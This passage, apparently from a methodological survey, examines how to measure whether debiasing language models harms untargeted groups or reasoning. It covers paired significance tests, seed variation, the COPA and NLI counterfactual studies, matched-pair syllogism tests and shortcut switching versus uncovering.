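For a score near 50, the standard error is about 50/√n points, where n is the number of items. That is 5.7 points for 78 items and 1.6 points for 976. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so a score of 50 from 78 items is compatible with a true value from 39 to 61.

The Christian scores in the tables change in steps of about 1.2 points, which suggests a sample of about this size, roughly 83 items (100/83 ≈ 1.2). LLaMA-2's increase of 1.28 points for Christians therefore amounts to about one item.

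StereoSet has more items about gender, but TinyBERT's increase of 0.36 points for women is even smaller. Nadeem and colleagues list 1,026 within-sentence gender items in the full dataset. Even if all of them were about women, the standard error would be 1.6 points, over four times the increase.

The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the items are not independent. StereoSet has 623 within-sentence items about religion but only 12 religious terms, or about 52 items per term. The 83 Christian items may therefore cover only one or two terms, such as "Bible" or "church", and a model that has a strong association with one term will tend to answer many of its items the same way. Miller's correction for such clusters is

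SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) )

where SE is now a proportion, s_i is the result on item i (0 or 1), s̄ is the average, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different items in the same cluster. On one reading test, the clustered standard error was three times the simple one. With only one or two terms, even this formula gives an unreliable answer, and the better solution is to test more terms.

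Another problem with the racial scores is that "Black" and "Caucasian" are not among StereoSet's target terms, which include "African Americans", "Ethiopian", "White people" and "Italian". Both scores therefore depend on how someone sorted such terms into groups.

### Testing the same items twice

These standard errors are for single scores. The standard error of a change can be much smaller, because both models answer the same items. An item on which both models choose the stereotype raises both scores equally, so it cancels out of the difference. A paired test therefore counts only the items on which the models disagree.

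Here is an invented example with 400 items.

| | After: stereotype | After: anti-stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Before: stereotype | 204 | 8 |
| Before: anti-stereotype | 24 | 164 |

The stereotype score rises from 53 (212 items) to 57 (228 items). An unpaired test treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of items. Each score has a standard error of about 2.5, so the difference has a standard error of √(2.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.5. The 4-point increase is only 1.1 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

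For the paired test, let b be the number of items that switched to the stereotype and c the number that switched away from it. The change and its standard error, in points, are

change = 100 × (b − c) / n

SE_paired = (100 / n) × √( b + c − (b − c)² / n )

With b = 24, c = 8 and n = 400, the standard error is 0.25 × √(32 − 0.64) = 1.4 points, so the same increase of 4 points is now 2.9 standard errors. The sign test is an exact version of this check. If a fair coin were tossed 32 times, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 8 would be about 0.7%.

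Pairing helps only if the models agree on most items. If 100 items had switched to the stereotype and 84 had switched away from it, the score would still have risen by 4 points, but the paired standard error would have been 3.4 points.

Wang (2025) reports in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that on a coding test with 164 questions, two typical models have to differ by 11 percentage points for an unpaired test to find a significant difference, but only by 8 for a paired one. Averaging repeated answers as well reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. StereoSet doesn't need repeated answers because it compares the models' probabilities directly.

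You cannot tell from average scores how many items switched in each direction, so the tables of Zheng and colleagues are not enough to run these tests. The LLaMA-2 result for Christians is an exception, because if the net change is one item, the switches are split as evenly as an odd number can be, and the sign test gives p = 1 no matter how many items switched.

Testing many groups produces false alarms, as testing many words does. At the 5% level, about 12 of the 235 untargeted changes would appear statistically significant even if none were real. To reduce false alarms, a researcher can use a stricter threshold or name in advance the few groups that matter most. *evalci* (2026) describes a free software library for comparing models item by item.

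### One seed is not enough

A paired test can show that two models differ, but not that the edited text caused the difference. Training starts from random parameters and processes the text in random order, so two models trained on identical text will also disagree on some items. Zheng and colleagues used a single seed and ran no significance tests on the stereotype scores. They acknowledge this and present their results as trends.

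The baseline scores for women and Muslims may have been unusual. In TinyBERT's pretraining, removing stereotypes about any of the other five groups raised the female score, and the Muslim score likewise fell after removing stereotypes about any other group. The edits may have caused these changes, but every comparison used the same baseline, so a baseline that happened to score low for women and high for Muslims would produce the same pattern.

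It's also unclear what the baseline was. A caption describes it as the original release of TinyBERT, but its Muslim score is 64.28 in one setting and 59.78 in another, so it can't be the same model in both. On CrowS-Pairs, the TinyBERT baseline has identical scores in every setting, even where the debiased models were trained on only 5% of the text. Its religion score is 46.67, and all 15 models pretrained on the full edited corpora score higher. Some or all of that increase may come from how the models were trained rather than the edits.

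In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) tested how much scores vary between seeds by training models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. This range includes the sizes of TinyBERT and GPT-2. General performance was mostly stable across seeds, but measures of gender bias, including CrowS-Pairs, varied widely. They suspect that the tests are unreliable and that the models' actual bias varied less.

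The models' individual answers varied too, even on ordinary science questions. Agreement between seeds had a Cohen's κ of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two models each chose all four options equally often, they would give the same answer to about 62% of the questions at this κ.

Bias measurements can also vary between fine-tuning runs. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured cognitive biases, such as being swayed by how a question is framed, in models fine-tuned with three random seeds. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much higher with another, though averaging over the seeds gave clearer trends. A measure based on a Llama model's internal representations, in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026), was more stable, with a standard deviation of 0.003 across three fine-tuning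 runs.

### A test plan for side effects

To find out whether an edit affects untargeted groups, a researcher needs models trained on three versions of the corpus: the original text, the edited text, and the original text with randomly chosen sentences removed. If the edit removes text, the random removal should take out the same number of words. This third version serves the same purpose as the duplication control of Trhlik and colleagues. If the Christian score rises equally after removing mentions of women and after removing random sentences, the missing mentions of women are not the cause.

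Many randomly chosen Wikipedia sentences are not about people, whereas every sentence that mentions women is. A stricter control would remove sentences about people outside the target group.

Each version needs several seeds, and all three should use the same ones. Suppose five pairs of edited and unedited models give these changes in the Black score: +3.3, −0.8, +1.9, +0.4 and −1.3. A researcher who ran only the first pair would report a side effect of 3.3 points. The average of all five is 0.7, with a standard error of 0.85 (the standard deviation, 1.9, divided by √5), so there is no good evidence of an effect.

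Another check is to compare the unedited models with one another. If a method often finds "side effects" between models trained on the same unedited text, its other findings are not credible either. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, which compares two samples from the same model.

The results should include a separate score for every group, with its distance from 50 and the number of items and terms it is based on. Publishing the item-level results lets others run paired tests. Those tests should treat all items about one term as a cluster and correct for the number of groups tested. A second benchmark is worth running because StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs often disagreed.

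All this is feasible for small models. Each model in the study by Trhlik and colleagues took under 30 GPU-hours, so five seeds for each of three corpora would take less than 450. Pretraining 15 versions of a large model is not feasible, but a researcher can still fine-tune with several seeds and run paired tests on every group.

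## Testing the rebalanced model on reasoning tasks

Unlike StereoSet items, reasoning questions have correct answers, so they can show whether rebalancing has changed how a model reasons. A model with a semantic bias gets them wrong in a predictable direction. Psychologists call this a content effect in people, who tend to judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, regardless of its logic. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews evidence that language models do the same. In one experiment it cites, models preferred plausible conclusions to implausible ones, whether or not the conclusions followed from the premises.

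Rebalancing could make this worse. Once single words no longer predict the answer, the next easiest clue for a model to use may be which answer is on the same topic as the question. Few researchers have tested this directly. The clearest evidence comes from the results of models more than five years old on COPA, a small test of causal reasoning.

### Balanced COPA

A COPA item gives a premise and two alternatives and asks which is the more likely cause or effect. For "The man broke his toe", the correct cause is "He dropped a hammer on his foot" and the wrong one is "He got a hole in his sock". Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, found that the correct answer could sometimes be guessed from the wording of the alternatives. In 21.2% of the 500 training items, the word "a" appeared in only one of the two alternatives, and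 that alternative was correct 57.5% of the time. Even when trained without the premises, RoBERTa-large chose correctly 59.6% of the time.

To remove these clues, five people wrote a second premise for every training item, one that made the wrong alternative correct. For the item about the broken toe, the new premise was "The man hid his feet", which a hole in his sock would explain. Each alternative is then correct once and wrong once, so no word in the alternatives predicts the answer.

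Kavumba and colleagues called a test item easy if the model without premises solved it in all three runs (190 items) and hard otherwise (310). The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Training data | Training items | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | original | 500 | 83.9 | 71.9 |
| | balanced | 500 | 76.8 | 72.8 |
| | balanced | 1,000 | 74.7 | 74.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | original | 500 | 91.6 | 85.3 |
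| | balanced | 500 | 87.4 | 85.4 |
| | balanced | 1,000 | 88.9 | 89.0 |

Balancing narrowed the gap between easy and hard items, but with 500 training items in both cases, almost all of the narrowing came from lower accuracy on the easy items. Accuracy on the hard items rose by at most 0.9 points, well within the variation between runs, so although the models had lost a shortcut, they had not clearly improved at causal reasoning.

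In 2021, researchers in Shanghai tested what such models rely on instead. They suspected that the models pick the alternative closest in topic to the premise, so they wrote items in which one alternative is the premise's cause and the other is its effect. For "The accident was my fault", the cause is "I was absent-minded" and the effect is "I felt guilty". Both are on topic, so a model that relies on topic cannot tell which one answers the question. Every premise appears twice, once with a question about its cause and once with a question about its effect, so each alternative is correct once and the words stay balanced. The researchers trained four models on the original and the balanced COPA data, with 20 random seeds each, and excluded the runs that failed to learn the training set.

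| Model | Hard COPA items: original data | Hard COPA items: balanced data | Cause or effect: original data | Cause or effect: balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 61.6 | 69.7 | 51.5 | 51.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 83.1 | 87.0 | 73.0 | 69.2 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 86.9 | 88.0 | 80.5 | 71.4 |
| DeBERTa-large | 88.6 | 90.5 | 72.3 | 69.8 |

After training on balanced data, all four models did better on the hard items and worse at telling causes from effects. BERT's score had little room to fall, since it was already close to the 50% expected from guessing.

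A second test added the premise as a third possible answer. A sentence can't be its own cause, but nothing is closer to it in meaning. After training on the original data, ALBERT's accuracy was 14.7 points lower with the premise added than with a random sentence added. After training on the balanced data, it was 25.2 points lower. The gap also grew for BERT (from 47.6 to 50.3 points) and RoBERTa (from 16.6 to 19.9), but shrank slightly for DeBERTa (from 12.9 to 12.2).

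The researchers suggest that the models learned more about similarity because each pair of alternatives appears twice in the balanced data. Balancing itself may also contribute. When the alternatives alone don't reveal the answer, a model can only learn from how well each one fits the premise, and being on the same topic is an easy kind of fit to learn. Separating the two explanations would require repeating the tests with the 500-item version of the balanced data, which this experiment did not include.

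### Label-flipping edits in inference data

The new COPA premises are label-flipping edits, since they change the correct answer. Crowd workers had made similar edits to SNLI, changing as few words as possible so that a model would learn to use the changed words and ignore the rest. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) found that these edits could strengthen the biases they were meant to remove.

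Hypotheses with a negation word were contradictions even more often in the edited data than in the original. Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on each dataset and tested it on items where the hypothesis contains a negation but does not contradict the premise. With the edited data, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6% on artificial items, which had "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis, and from 63.3% to 55.7% on ordinary MNLI items.

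The evidence on word overlap is weaker. Hypotheses whose words nearly all occur in the premise are more often labeled entailment, and the edits increased this skew. But the models trained on original and edited data both scored below 10% on a test where overlap is misleading, so the test had almost no room to show a worse bias. As with the bigrams after reweighting, the results show that the bias got worse in the data, but not that it got worse in the model.

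Joshi and He also sorted the edits by type, trained models on one type at a time, and tested each model on the other types. Each training set had 700 original examples and 700 edited ones. The "insert" edits only add words to a sentence.

| Training data | Insert items | Word-replacement items | Quantifier items | Negation items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unedited SNLI | 74.94% | 75.16% | 74.36% | 69.25% |
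| "insert" edits | 79.30% | 67.83% | 66.31% | 55.00% |

The model trained on insertions improved on insertions and got worse on the other three types of edit. The largest drop, on negation, is the least certain because there were only 80 negation items, and the drop amounts to about 11 of them. When Joshi and He repeated the experiment with different samples of the data, the gap shrank to 9 points. With 7,000 training examples, of which 10% were edits, both models scored 77.25% on negation. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, they replaced 683 of 9,427 training examples with edits, and accuracy mostly rose, even on types of edit the model had not seen. The harm therefore seems to arise mainly when one kind of edit dominates a small training set.

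### Why unedited features look spurious

Suppose a premise describes a lady with two children who are eating pizza. To turn the hypothesis "The two children are eating something" into a contradiction, a worker can change "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every worker changes the verb, the number of children looks irrelevant. Joshi and He make this precise with a simple linear model:

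1. The label y is +1 or −1, equally often. Each example has robust features, whose link with the label always holds, and spurious features, whose link may fail in new data. Given the label, their values vary around averages of yμ_r and yμ_s.
2. In the original data, both kinds of feature predict the label. A linear model that minimizes squared error has no way to tell them apart, so it gives weight to both.
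3. A complete edit flips the label and moves every robust feature to the average of the opposite class, while the spurious features stay the same. Each spurious value then occurs equally often with both labels, and the model learns to give it no weight.
4. An incomplete edit moves only some robust features. The others stay the same while the label flips, so they too occur equally often with both labels. The model drops them along with the spurious ones.

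Proposition 1 of the paper gives a condition under which incomplete edits are worse than none. It assumes unlimited data, a variance of 1 for every feature within each class, ‖μ_r‖ = ‖μ_s‖ = 1, and spurious features that are pure noise in the test data. The error is the average squared difference from the predictions of an ideal model that uses only the robust features. Joshi and He state that incomplete edits give a larger error than unedited data if

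‖μ_r1‖² < (1 + √13) / 6 ≈ 0.767

where μ_r1 is the part of μ_r that belongs to the edited features. Since ‖μ_r‖² is 1, ‖μ_r1‖² is the edited share of the robust signal. By this result, edits that cover less than about 77% of the signal do more harm than good.

That threshold is too high, because the proof leaves out a term. Edited and unedited robust features both follow the label, so they vary together, and this covariance reduces the error. If a stands for ‖μ_r1‖², the full calculation gives

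error with incomplete edits = (1 − a) / (2 × (1 + a))

error with unedited data = 1/6

The two are equal when a is 1/2, so incomplete edits do harm only if they cover less than half of the signal. If they cover 60%, for instance, the error is 0.125, compared with 0.167 for unedited data. The main argument still holds after the correction, but neither threshold can be applied directly in practice, because nobody can measure how much of the "robust signal" in a real text an edit has covered.

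Joshi and He tested whether varying the edits helps. With the training set fixed at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MNLI rose as they included more types of edit. Stronger pretraining reduced the benefit of editing. BERT did about as well on MNLI after training on edited SNLI data (60.2%) as on unedited data (59.7%), but RoBERTa did worse with edited data (70.0%) than with unedited data (73.8%).

### Word frequency in larger models

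The closest evidence on larger models comes from Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on counterfactual inference data, in which the logic is valid but the statements need not be true. Earlier work had found that this data improved inference and reduced hallucinations.

However, the data has its own skew in verb frequency. When the hypothesis follows from the premise, its verbs are on average 5.8 times as frequent in general English as the premise's verbs. When it doesn't follow, the premise's verbs are more frequent. Cheng and colleagues divided a separate test set into items where this pattern predicts the right answer and items where it predicts the wrong one. The table gives the AUC, which measures how well a model separates entailments from non-entailments.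 A perfect score is 100.

| Model | Pattern helps: before | Pattern helps: after | Pattern misleads: before | Pattern misleads: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.0 | 85.2 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 73.5 | 80.8 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 83.6 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 84.3 | 85.3 | 70.6 | 69.7 |

The gap in scores between items where the frequency pattern helps and items where it misleads widened in every model, from 12.3 to 22.7 points in LLaMA-3-8B. Cheng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning made the models rely more on frequency. But most of the widening came from higher scores on the items where the pattern helps. Scores on the other items changed by less than 3 points, rising in two models and falling in two.

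The models may have learned a valid inference from specific statements to general ones, such as from "she whispers" to "she talks". General words also tend to be more common than specific ones. In WordNet, a database of word meanings, the more general verb of a pair was on average about three times as frequent. A model that had only become better at inferring the general from the specific would therefore produce the same results.

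Cheng and colleagues did not balance the verb frequencies, so their experiment did not test rebalancing. Fine-tuning the same models on a version of the data with matched verb frequencies would show how much of the improvement depends on the imbalance. The largest model changed least, so the results from the other three may not apply to frontier systems.

### Token probabilities and entailment

Most of the debiasing results in earlier sections come from comparing the token probabilities a model assigns to two sentences or words. Stereotypes can also affect a model's inferences. *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics* (Felkner, Lim and May, 2025) measured both kinds of bias with the same set of stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people.

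In the entailment test, the premise might be "James is queer" or "James is heterosexual", and the hypothesis might be "James is a danger to children". The right answer is always neutral, because neither premise is evidence for the hypothesis. The main score is the percentage of items on which the model gives entailment a higher probability with the premise about the minority than with the other premise. On both tests, a score of 50 means no overall preference.

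Felkner and colleagues compared three versions of each of nine models, which had 109 million to 1.6 billion parameters. One version was the original, one had further training on news about the LGBTQ+ community, and one had further training on tweets by its members. This kind of debiasing doesn't rebalance word counts. All 27 versions then learned the inference task from MNLI. The table shows four of the 18 comparisons.

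| Model | Debiasing text | Token-probability score | Entailment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base uncased | news | 74.49 → 45.71 | 62.53 → 51.27 |
| BERT-large cased | news | 70.69 → 58.52 | 63.22 → 79.50 |
| RoBERTa-base | tweets | 69.18 → 54.34 | 73.48 → 77.65 |
| GPT-2 XL | tweets | 66.15 → 36.73 | 60.50 → 48.31 |

In 17 of the 18 comparisons, the token-probability score moved closer to 50. In seven of those 17, the entailment score moved farther from 50, though in two cases by less than a point. GPT-2 XL ended up well into the anti-stereotypical range by token probability but almost neutral by entailment.

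Felkner and colleagues tried eight ways of turning entailment probabilities into a bias score. Across the three versions of the six BERT and RoBERTa models, the highest R² between any of these scores and the token-probability score was 0.328, so even the best match accounted for only about a third of the variation.

The entailment scores are not a reliable standard either. Only five of the 28 pairs among the eight had an R² above 0.5, and Felkner and colleagues fine-tuned each version once, so a jump like the one from 63.22 to 79.50 could partly be due to random variation between runs. They recommend using both kinds of test, along with tests on the task the model is meant for.

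Reasoning tests matter more for rebalancing than for most methods, because evening out how often "she" and "he" occur near "engineer" changes the proportions that a token-probability test measures. A better score on such a test confirms that training worked as intended, but it is weak evidence that the model will stop drawing conclusions from a person's gender. Someone who plans to use the model to screen job applications, for example, needs to test those conclusions separately.

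### The dispute over downstream performance

Researchers have disagreed about whether debiasing harms a model's performance on ordinary language tasks. In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) debiased models for gender, fine-tuned them, and tested them on GLUE, a set of tasks including MNLI, QNLI and QQP. After counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), BERT's average score went from 77.74 to 77.52 and GPT-2's from 73.01 to 74.21. Meade and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lets a model relearn whatever useful information debiasing removed.

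A simpler explanation for CDA is that it hardly changed these models. BERT's StereoSet score for gender fell only from 60.28 to 59.61, and GPT-2's rose from 62.65 to 64.02. A treatment with such a small effect on its target is unlikely to have large side effects.

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023), in *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models*, reply that GLUE averages understate the damage because too few items contain words that debiasing affects. Occupation words, for instance, appear in about 8% of QQP items and 9% of items in CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement. The researchers debiased BERT-base with CDA and scored the items with female words separately. On CoLA, performance fell by 1.36 points overall but by 3.42 points on items with female words. The drop was larger on these items in all nine tasks, averaging 1.6 points compared with 1.0 for all items.

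The direction is consistent, but the difference is small, and Kaneko and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary between runs. Their word counts also look wrong, because they find male words in 98% of the QNLI items and in every item of another task, WNLI. Their program may have counted "he" inside longer words such as "the". If so, it probably also counted "her" inside "there", and the items with "female words" include many that have nothing to do with women.

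The two experiments also differ in when they applied debiasing. Meade and colleagues trained on swapped Wikipedia sentences first and on ordinary task data afterwards, which gave the models a chance to relearn the bias. Kaneko and colleagues applied CDA to the task data during fine-tuning, so no unswapped training followed. Both findings could therefore be correct. Neither provides much evidence about semantic bias, because a model can lose accuracy on sentences about women without relying more on meaning.

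More recent work still mostly reports overall performance. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that its method lowered the stereotype scores of four models by 11.91 to 15.98 points while LMS changed by at most 1.42. GLUE is one of its checks for side effects. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) debias models with instructions and examples, and score them on three reasoning benchmarks and five bias benchmarks.

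*FairReason* (2025) varied the proportion of debiasing examples in a training set that otherwise consisted of reasoning examples. The best balance was about 20% debiasing examples. Going from 20% to 100% added only a few points on bias tests such as BBQ and greatly reduced performance on reasoning tasks. Part of that decline may be due to having fewer reasoning examples, since each debiasing example replaced one. Adding debiasing examples without removing any reasoning examples would show whether the debiasing examples themselves reduce reasoning performance.

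### Building a matched-pair test

An accuracy score can stay the same while a model's errors become more biased. To detect this, a test has to keep the logic of a question fixed and vary its words. Here are two such pairs:

| Logic | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All flowers need water. Roses are flowers. So roses need water. | All flowers need petrol. Roses are flowers. So roses need petrol. |
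| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All flowers need water. Cats need water. So cats are flowers. |

The model has to judge whether the conclusion follows. The correct answer is "yes" for both items in the first row and "no" for both in the second. Belief helps with the valid argument about roses and water and the invalid one about cats, and misleads on the other two.

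For n pairs, let b be the number in which the model gets only the helpful item right, and c the number in which it gets only the misleading item right. Then

content effect = 100 × (b − c) / n

A model that goes entirely by believability scores 100. One that gives the same answer to every question scores 0, which is why the test needs to report accuracy as well. Suppose that a researcher tests two models on 200 pairs, half of them valid, and gets these invented results:

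| | Trained on original data | Trained on rebalanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Both items right | 130 | 124 |
| Only the helpful item right | 40 | 62 |
| Only the misleading item right | 10 | 4 |
| Neither right | 20 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| Content effect | 15 | 29 |

The content effect almost doubled after rebalancing. Accuracy rose from 85% to 93% on items where belief helps, but fell from 70% to 64% on items where it misleads. Overall accuracy rose by a point, so a standard benchmark would not show this harm.

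To check whether the increase could be chance, we can score each pair +1 if the model gets only the helpful item right, −1 if only the misleading item, and 0 otherwise, then compare the two models pair by pair. If the score rose by one in 48 pairs, fell by one in 20, and stayed the same in the rest, the paired formula for stereotype scores gives a standard error of 0.5 × √(68 − 3.92) ≈ 4.0 points. The increase of 14 points is 3.5 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation for these items. Pairs built from the same sentence frame count as a cluster, and the comparison still needs several training runs for each version of the data.

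Results from small tests can be misleading here too. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry in a competition on judging syllogisms. Adding a debiasing term to the training loss cut the content effect from 8.29% to 1.04% on one subtask. On another, a combination of two such changes raised it from 2.13% to 4.26%, which matches an increase from 2 to 4 items out of 94.

The choice of words matters as much as the number of pairs. Some pairs should contain the words that rebalancing affected, or the test will have the weakness that Kaneko and colleagues found in GLUE. For example, "All surgeons have a licence. Mark has a licence. So Mark is a surgeon" is invalid, and it stays invalid if "Mark" becomes "Anna". A model that accepts the conclusion only for Mark is using a stereotype in place of the missing premise. The words within a pair should also be about equally common,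 unlike "water" and "petrol", since the results of Cheng and colleagues suggest that frequency can affect the answer.

A third version of each item can use invented words: "All blickets need water. Daxes need water. So daxes are blickets." Nobody has beliefs about daxes, so this version tests logic alone. If a rebalanced model does as well on it as before but has a larger content effect, its logic is intact and only its use of meaning has changed. In the same competition, *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) replaced the words of each syllogism with a standard form and had a rule-based program, rather than the language model, make the final judgement. This removed the content effect on English validity questions.

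Another useful check is to scramble the words within each answer. *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (2022) did this to the COPA alternatives, and RoBERTa still chose correctly 78% of the time. Items that most models can solve in scrambled form don't require understanding the sentence, so a matched-pair test should score them separately.

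## Whether debiasing creates, moves or uncovers a bias

Even a fair comparison between a debiased model and the original leaves open why an untargeted score got worse. There are four possible explanations:

| Explanation | What happened | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Created | Debiasing added a link that was in neither the original data nor the original model | The cue affects the model only after debiasing, and predicts the answer only in the changed data |
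| Switched | The model gives more weight to a cue that already predicted the answer | Changing this cue alone affects the model more than before, and the cue predicted the answer in the original data too |
| Uncovered | The removed cue used to offset another cue, whose weight is the same as before | Changing the other cue alone affects the model exactly as much as before |
| Chance | The test items or the training run happened to come out that way | The change disappears or reverses with new seeds or new items |

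A hypothetical toxicity classifier adds up its evidence as log-odds and flags a comment if the total is above zero. It used to count formal English as evidence that a comment was harmless, but debiasing removed that link. The table shows how the classifier scores a harmless comment in formal English that mentions Islam.

| Classifier | Content | Formal style | Mention of Islam | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
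| Before debiasing | −1.0 | −1.5 | +2.0 | −0.5 | passes |
| After, if the bias was uncovered | −1.0 | 0 | +2.0 | +1.0 | flagged |
| After, if the classifier switched | −1.0 | 0 | +3.0 | +2.0 | flagged |

The debiased classifier is wrong in both cases. To find out which one applies, a researcher can delete the mention of Islam and see how far the log-odds fall. If they fall by 2.0 both before and after debiasing, the original classifier was just as biased, and the formal style was hiding it. Undoing the debiasing would then only hide the bias again. If the fall grows from 2.0 to 3.0, debiasing has made the classifier rely more on the mention of Islam. Counting flagged comments isn't enough to tell the cases apart, because the count also depends on how close the comments were to the threshold.

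If deleting the mention made no difference before debiasing, debiasing may have created the bias, but confirming that requires the training data. Reweighting can create a link between words and a label, as it did between the word pair A and B and the negative label in the earlier example. A model that learns this link has a bias it could not have learned from the original data.

Researchers should rule out chance first, since it could explain most of the examples that Zheng and colleagues give.

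### Switching and uncovering in image models

The idea that models switch cues became prominent in work on images. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background matched the type of car in 95% of the training images. An object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, also matched the type of car in 95% of the images.

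They then tried four methods that use labels for one of the two cues. gDRO gives more weight to groups of images with a high loss. SUBG discards images until the groups are the same size. DI trains a separate output layer for each value of the cue, and DFR retrains only the last layer on balanced data. When a method reduced the influence of the background, accuracy fell on images where only the object was misleading, and the reverse happened when it reduced the influence of the object. Li and colleagues conclude that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut makes it rely more on the other.

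Their measure can't establish that, because it covers only images where the other cue points to the right answer. With ordinary training, a misleading object lowers accuracy by 13 points if the background is right (from 99.4% to 86.5%) and by 54 points if the background is wrong too (from 83.2% to 29.3%), an average of 33 points. After DI has removed the influence of the background, a misleading object lowers accuracy by about 28 points with either background. The average effect of the object therefore went down, although the reported gap rose from 11 to 27 points.

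The table gives both measures, in percentage points, for the cue each method did not target. The average effects follow from the reported gaps and each group's share of the training images.

| Method | Object: reported gap | Object: average effect | Background: reported gap | Background: average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.3 | 33.4 | 15.4 | 37.4 |
| gDRO | 26.9 | 40.5 | 31.4 | 43.8 |
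| DI | 27.0 | 27.9 | 36.1 | 38.3 |
| SUBG | 36.4 | 37.7 | 60.2 | 64.2 |
| DFR | 13.6 | 32.0 | 19.1 | 38.5 |

The reported gap widened in all eight cases, but in seven of them the average effect changed by about 7 points or less, and sometimes fell. In those seven, debiasing seems mostly to have uncovered an existing bias. With SUBG and labels for the object, the effect of the background rose from 37 to 64 points, which looks more like a switch to the background. SUBG discards about 90% of the images here, and the background is the easier cue to learn. After one pass through the data, an ordinary classifier's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of images and the object in 60.6%.

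One of their other results could be chance. Many pictures of cartons in ImageNet, a standard image collection, carry a watermark, and models learned to use it. Adding a watermark to the test images raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points after ordinary training, and by 36 points after training with altered textures or backgrounds. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the six-point difference is three images.

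Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, works out when uncovering turns a right answer into a wrong one. In the model's simplest form, each cue agrees with the correct label in a share ρ of the training examples and has the strength

s = log [ ρ / (1 − ρ) ]

For a given input, the margin in favour of the right answer is

M = s(real evidence) + Σ s(helpful cues) − Σ s(misleading cues)

Removing a helpful cue makes the answer wrong exactly when

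0 < M ≤ s(removed cue)

In the toxicity example, the margin is 0.5 and the style cue has a strength of 1.5, so removing the cue causes an error. The weights of the other cues don't change, so a group's accuracy can fall without the model switching to other cues. The lowest group accuracy never falls, because in the worst case every remaining cue is misleading and removing one can only help.

Alavi tested this on photographs of birds in which the background and a watermark were both clues to the answer. Removing the background's influence lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, and removing the watermark's influence lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% where only the background was misleading. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background's influence removed, to 85.8% with the watermark's removed, and to 98.2% with both removed.

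The theory assumes that the cues are independent once the label is known, but words rarely are. If "nobody" and "is" always occurred together, a model could divide the weight between them in any proportion. An edit that made "nobody" uninformative would then push all the weight onto "is", which would be real switching. I therefore expect more switching in text than in these images.

After training on the balanced COPA data, three of the four models seemed to rely more on similarity in meaning, which is some evidence that language models switch from one shortcut to another. The researchers could see this only because they tested for similarity. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that a test for known shortcuts does not show whether a model has moved to an unknown one.

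### The "No Free Lunch" study

Chand and colleagues argue that reducing one social bias in a language model often worsens others. They used ten models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and four methods that leave the training data alone:

- **Logit steering** finds the direction in the model's activations that separates pairs such as "He is" and "She is", and removes it from the second-to-last layer.
- **Activation patching** does the same in the last five layers.
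- **Prompt debiasing** puts an instruction to avoid stereotypes in front of each test item.
- **BiasEdit** changes a few of the model's weights so that stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences become equally likely.

The study applied each method to each model four times, targeting gender, race, religion and profession in turn, and scored every result for all four biases. Of the 640 evaluations, 160 measured the targeted bias and 480 measured one of the others. The combined StereoSet score, iCAT, improved significantly in 20.6% of the evaluations of the targeted bias and worsened significantly in 31.5% of the evaluations of other biases.

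These percentages correspond to about 33 on-target improvements and 151 off-target losses. The 33 runs that improved on their target bias had only 99 off-target scores between them, so at least 52 of the losses came from runs with no significant gain on the target. The percentages therefore do not show that debiasing trades one bias for another.

Results on the stereotype score (SS) were similar. BiasEdit lowered it on the target in 72.5% of runs, prompt debiasing in 45%, activation patching in 42.5% and logit steering in 35%. In total, the score fell in 78 of 160 runs, or just under half. This may overstate their success, because any decrease counted, even one that started below the neutral score of 50. BiasEdit was also trained on StereoSet items, which may have helped it.

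iCAT can fall because the language modelling score (LMS) falls, even if bias doesn't increase. LMS fell in seven of the ten models.

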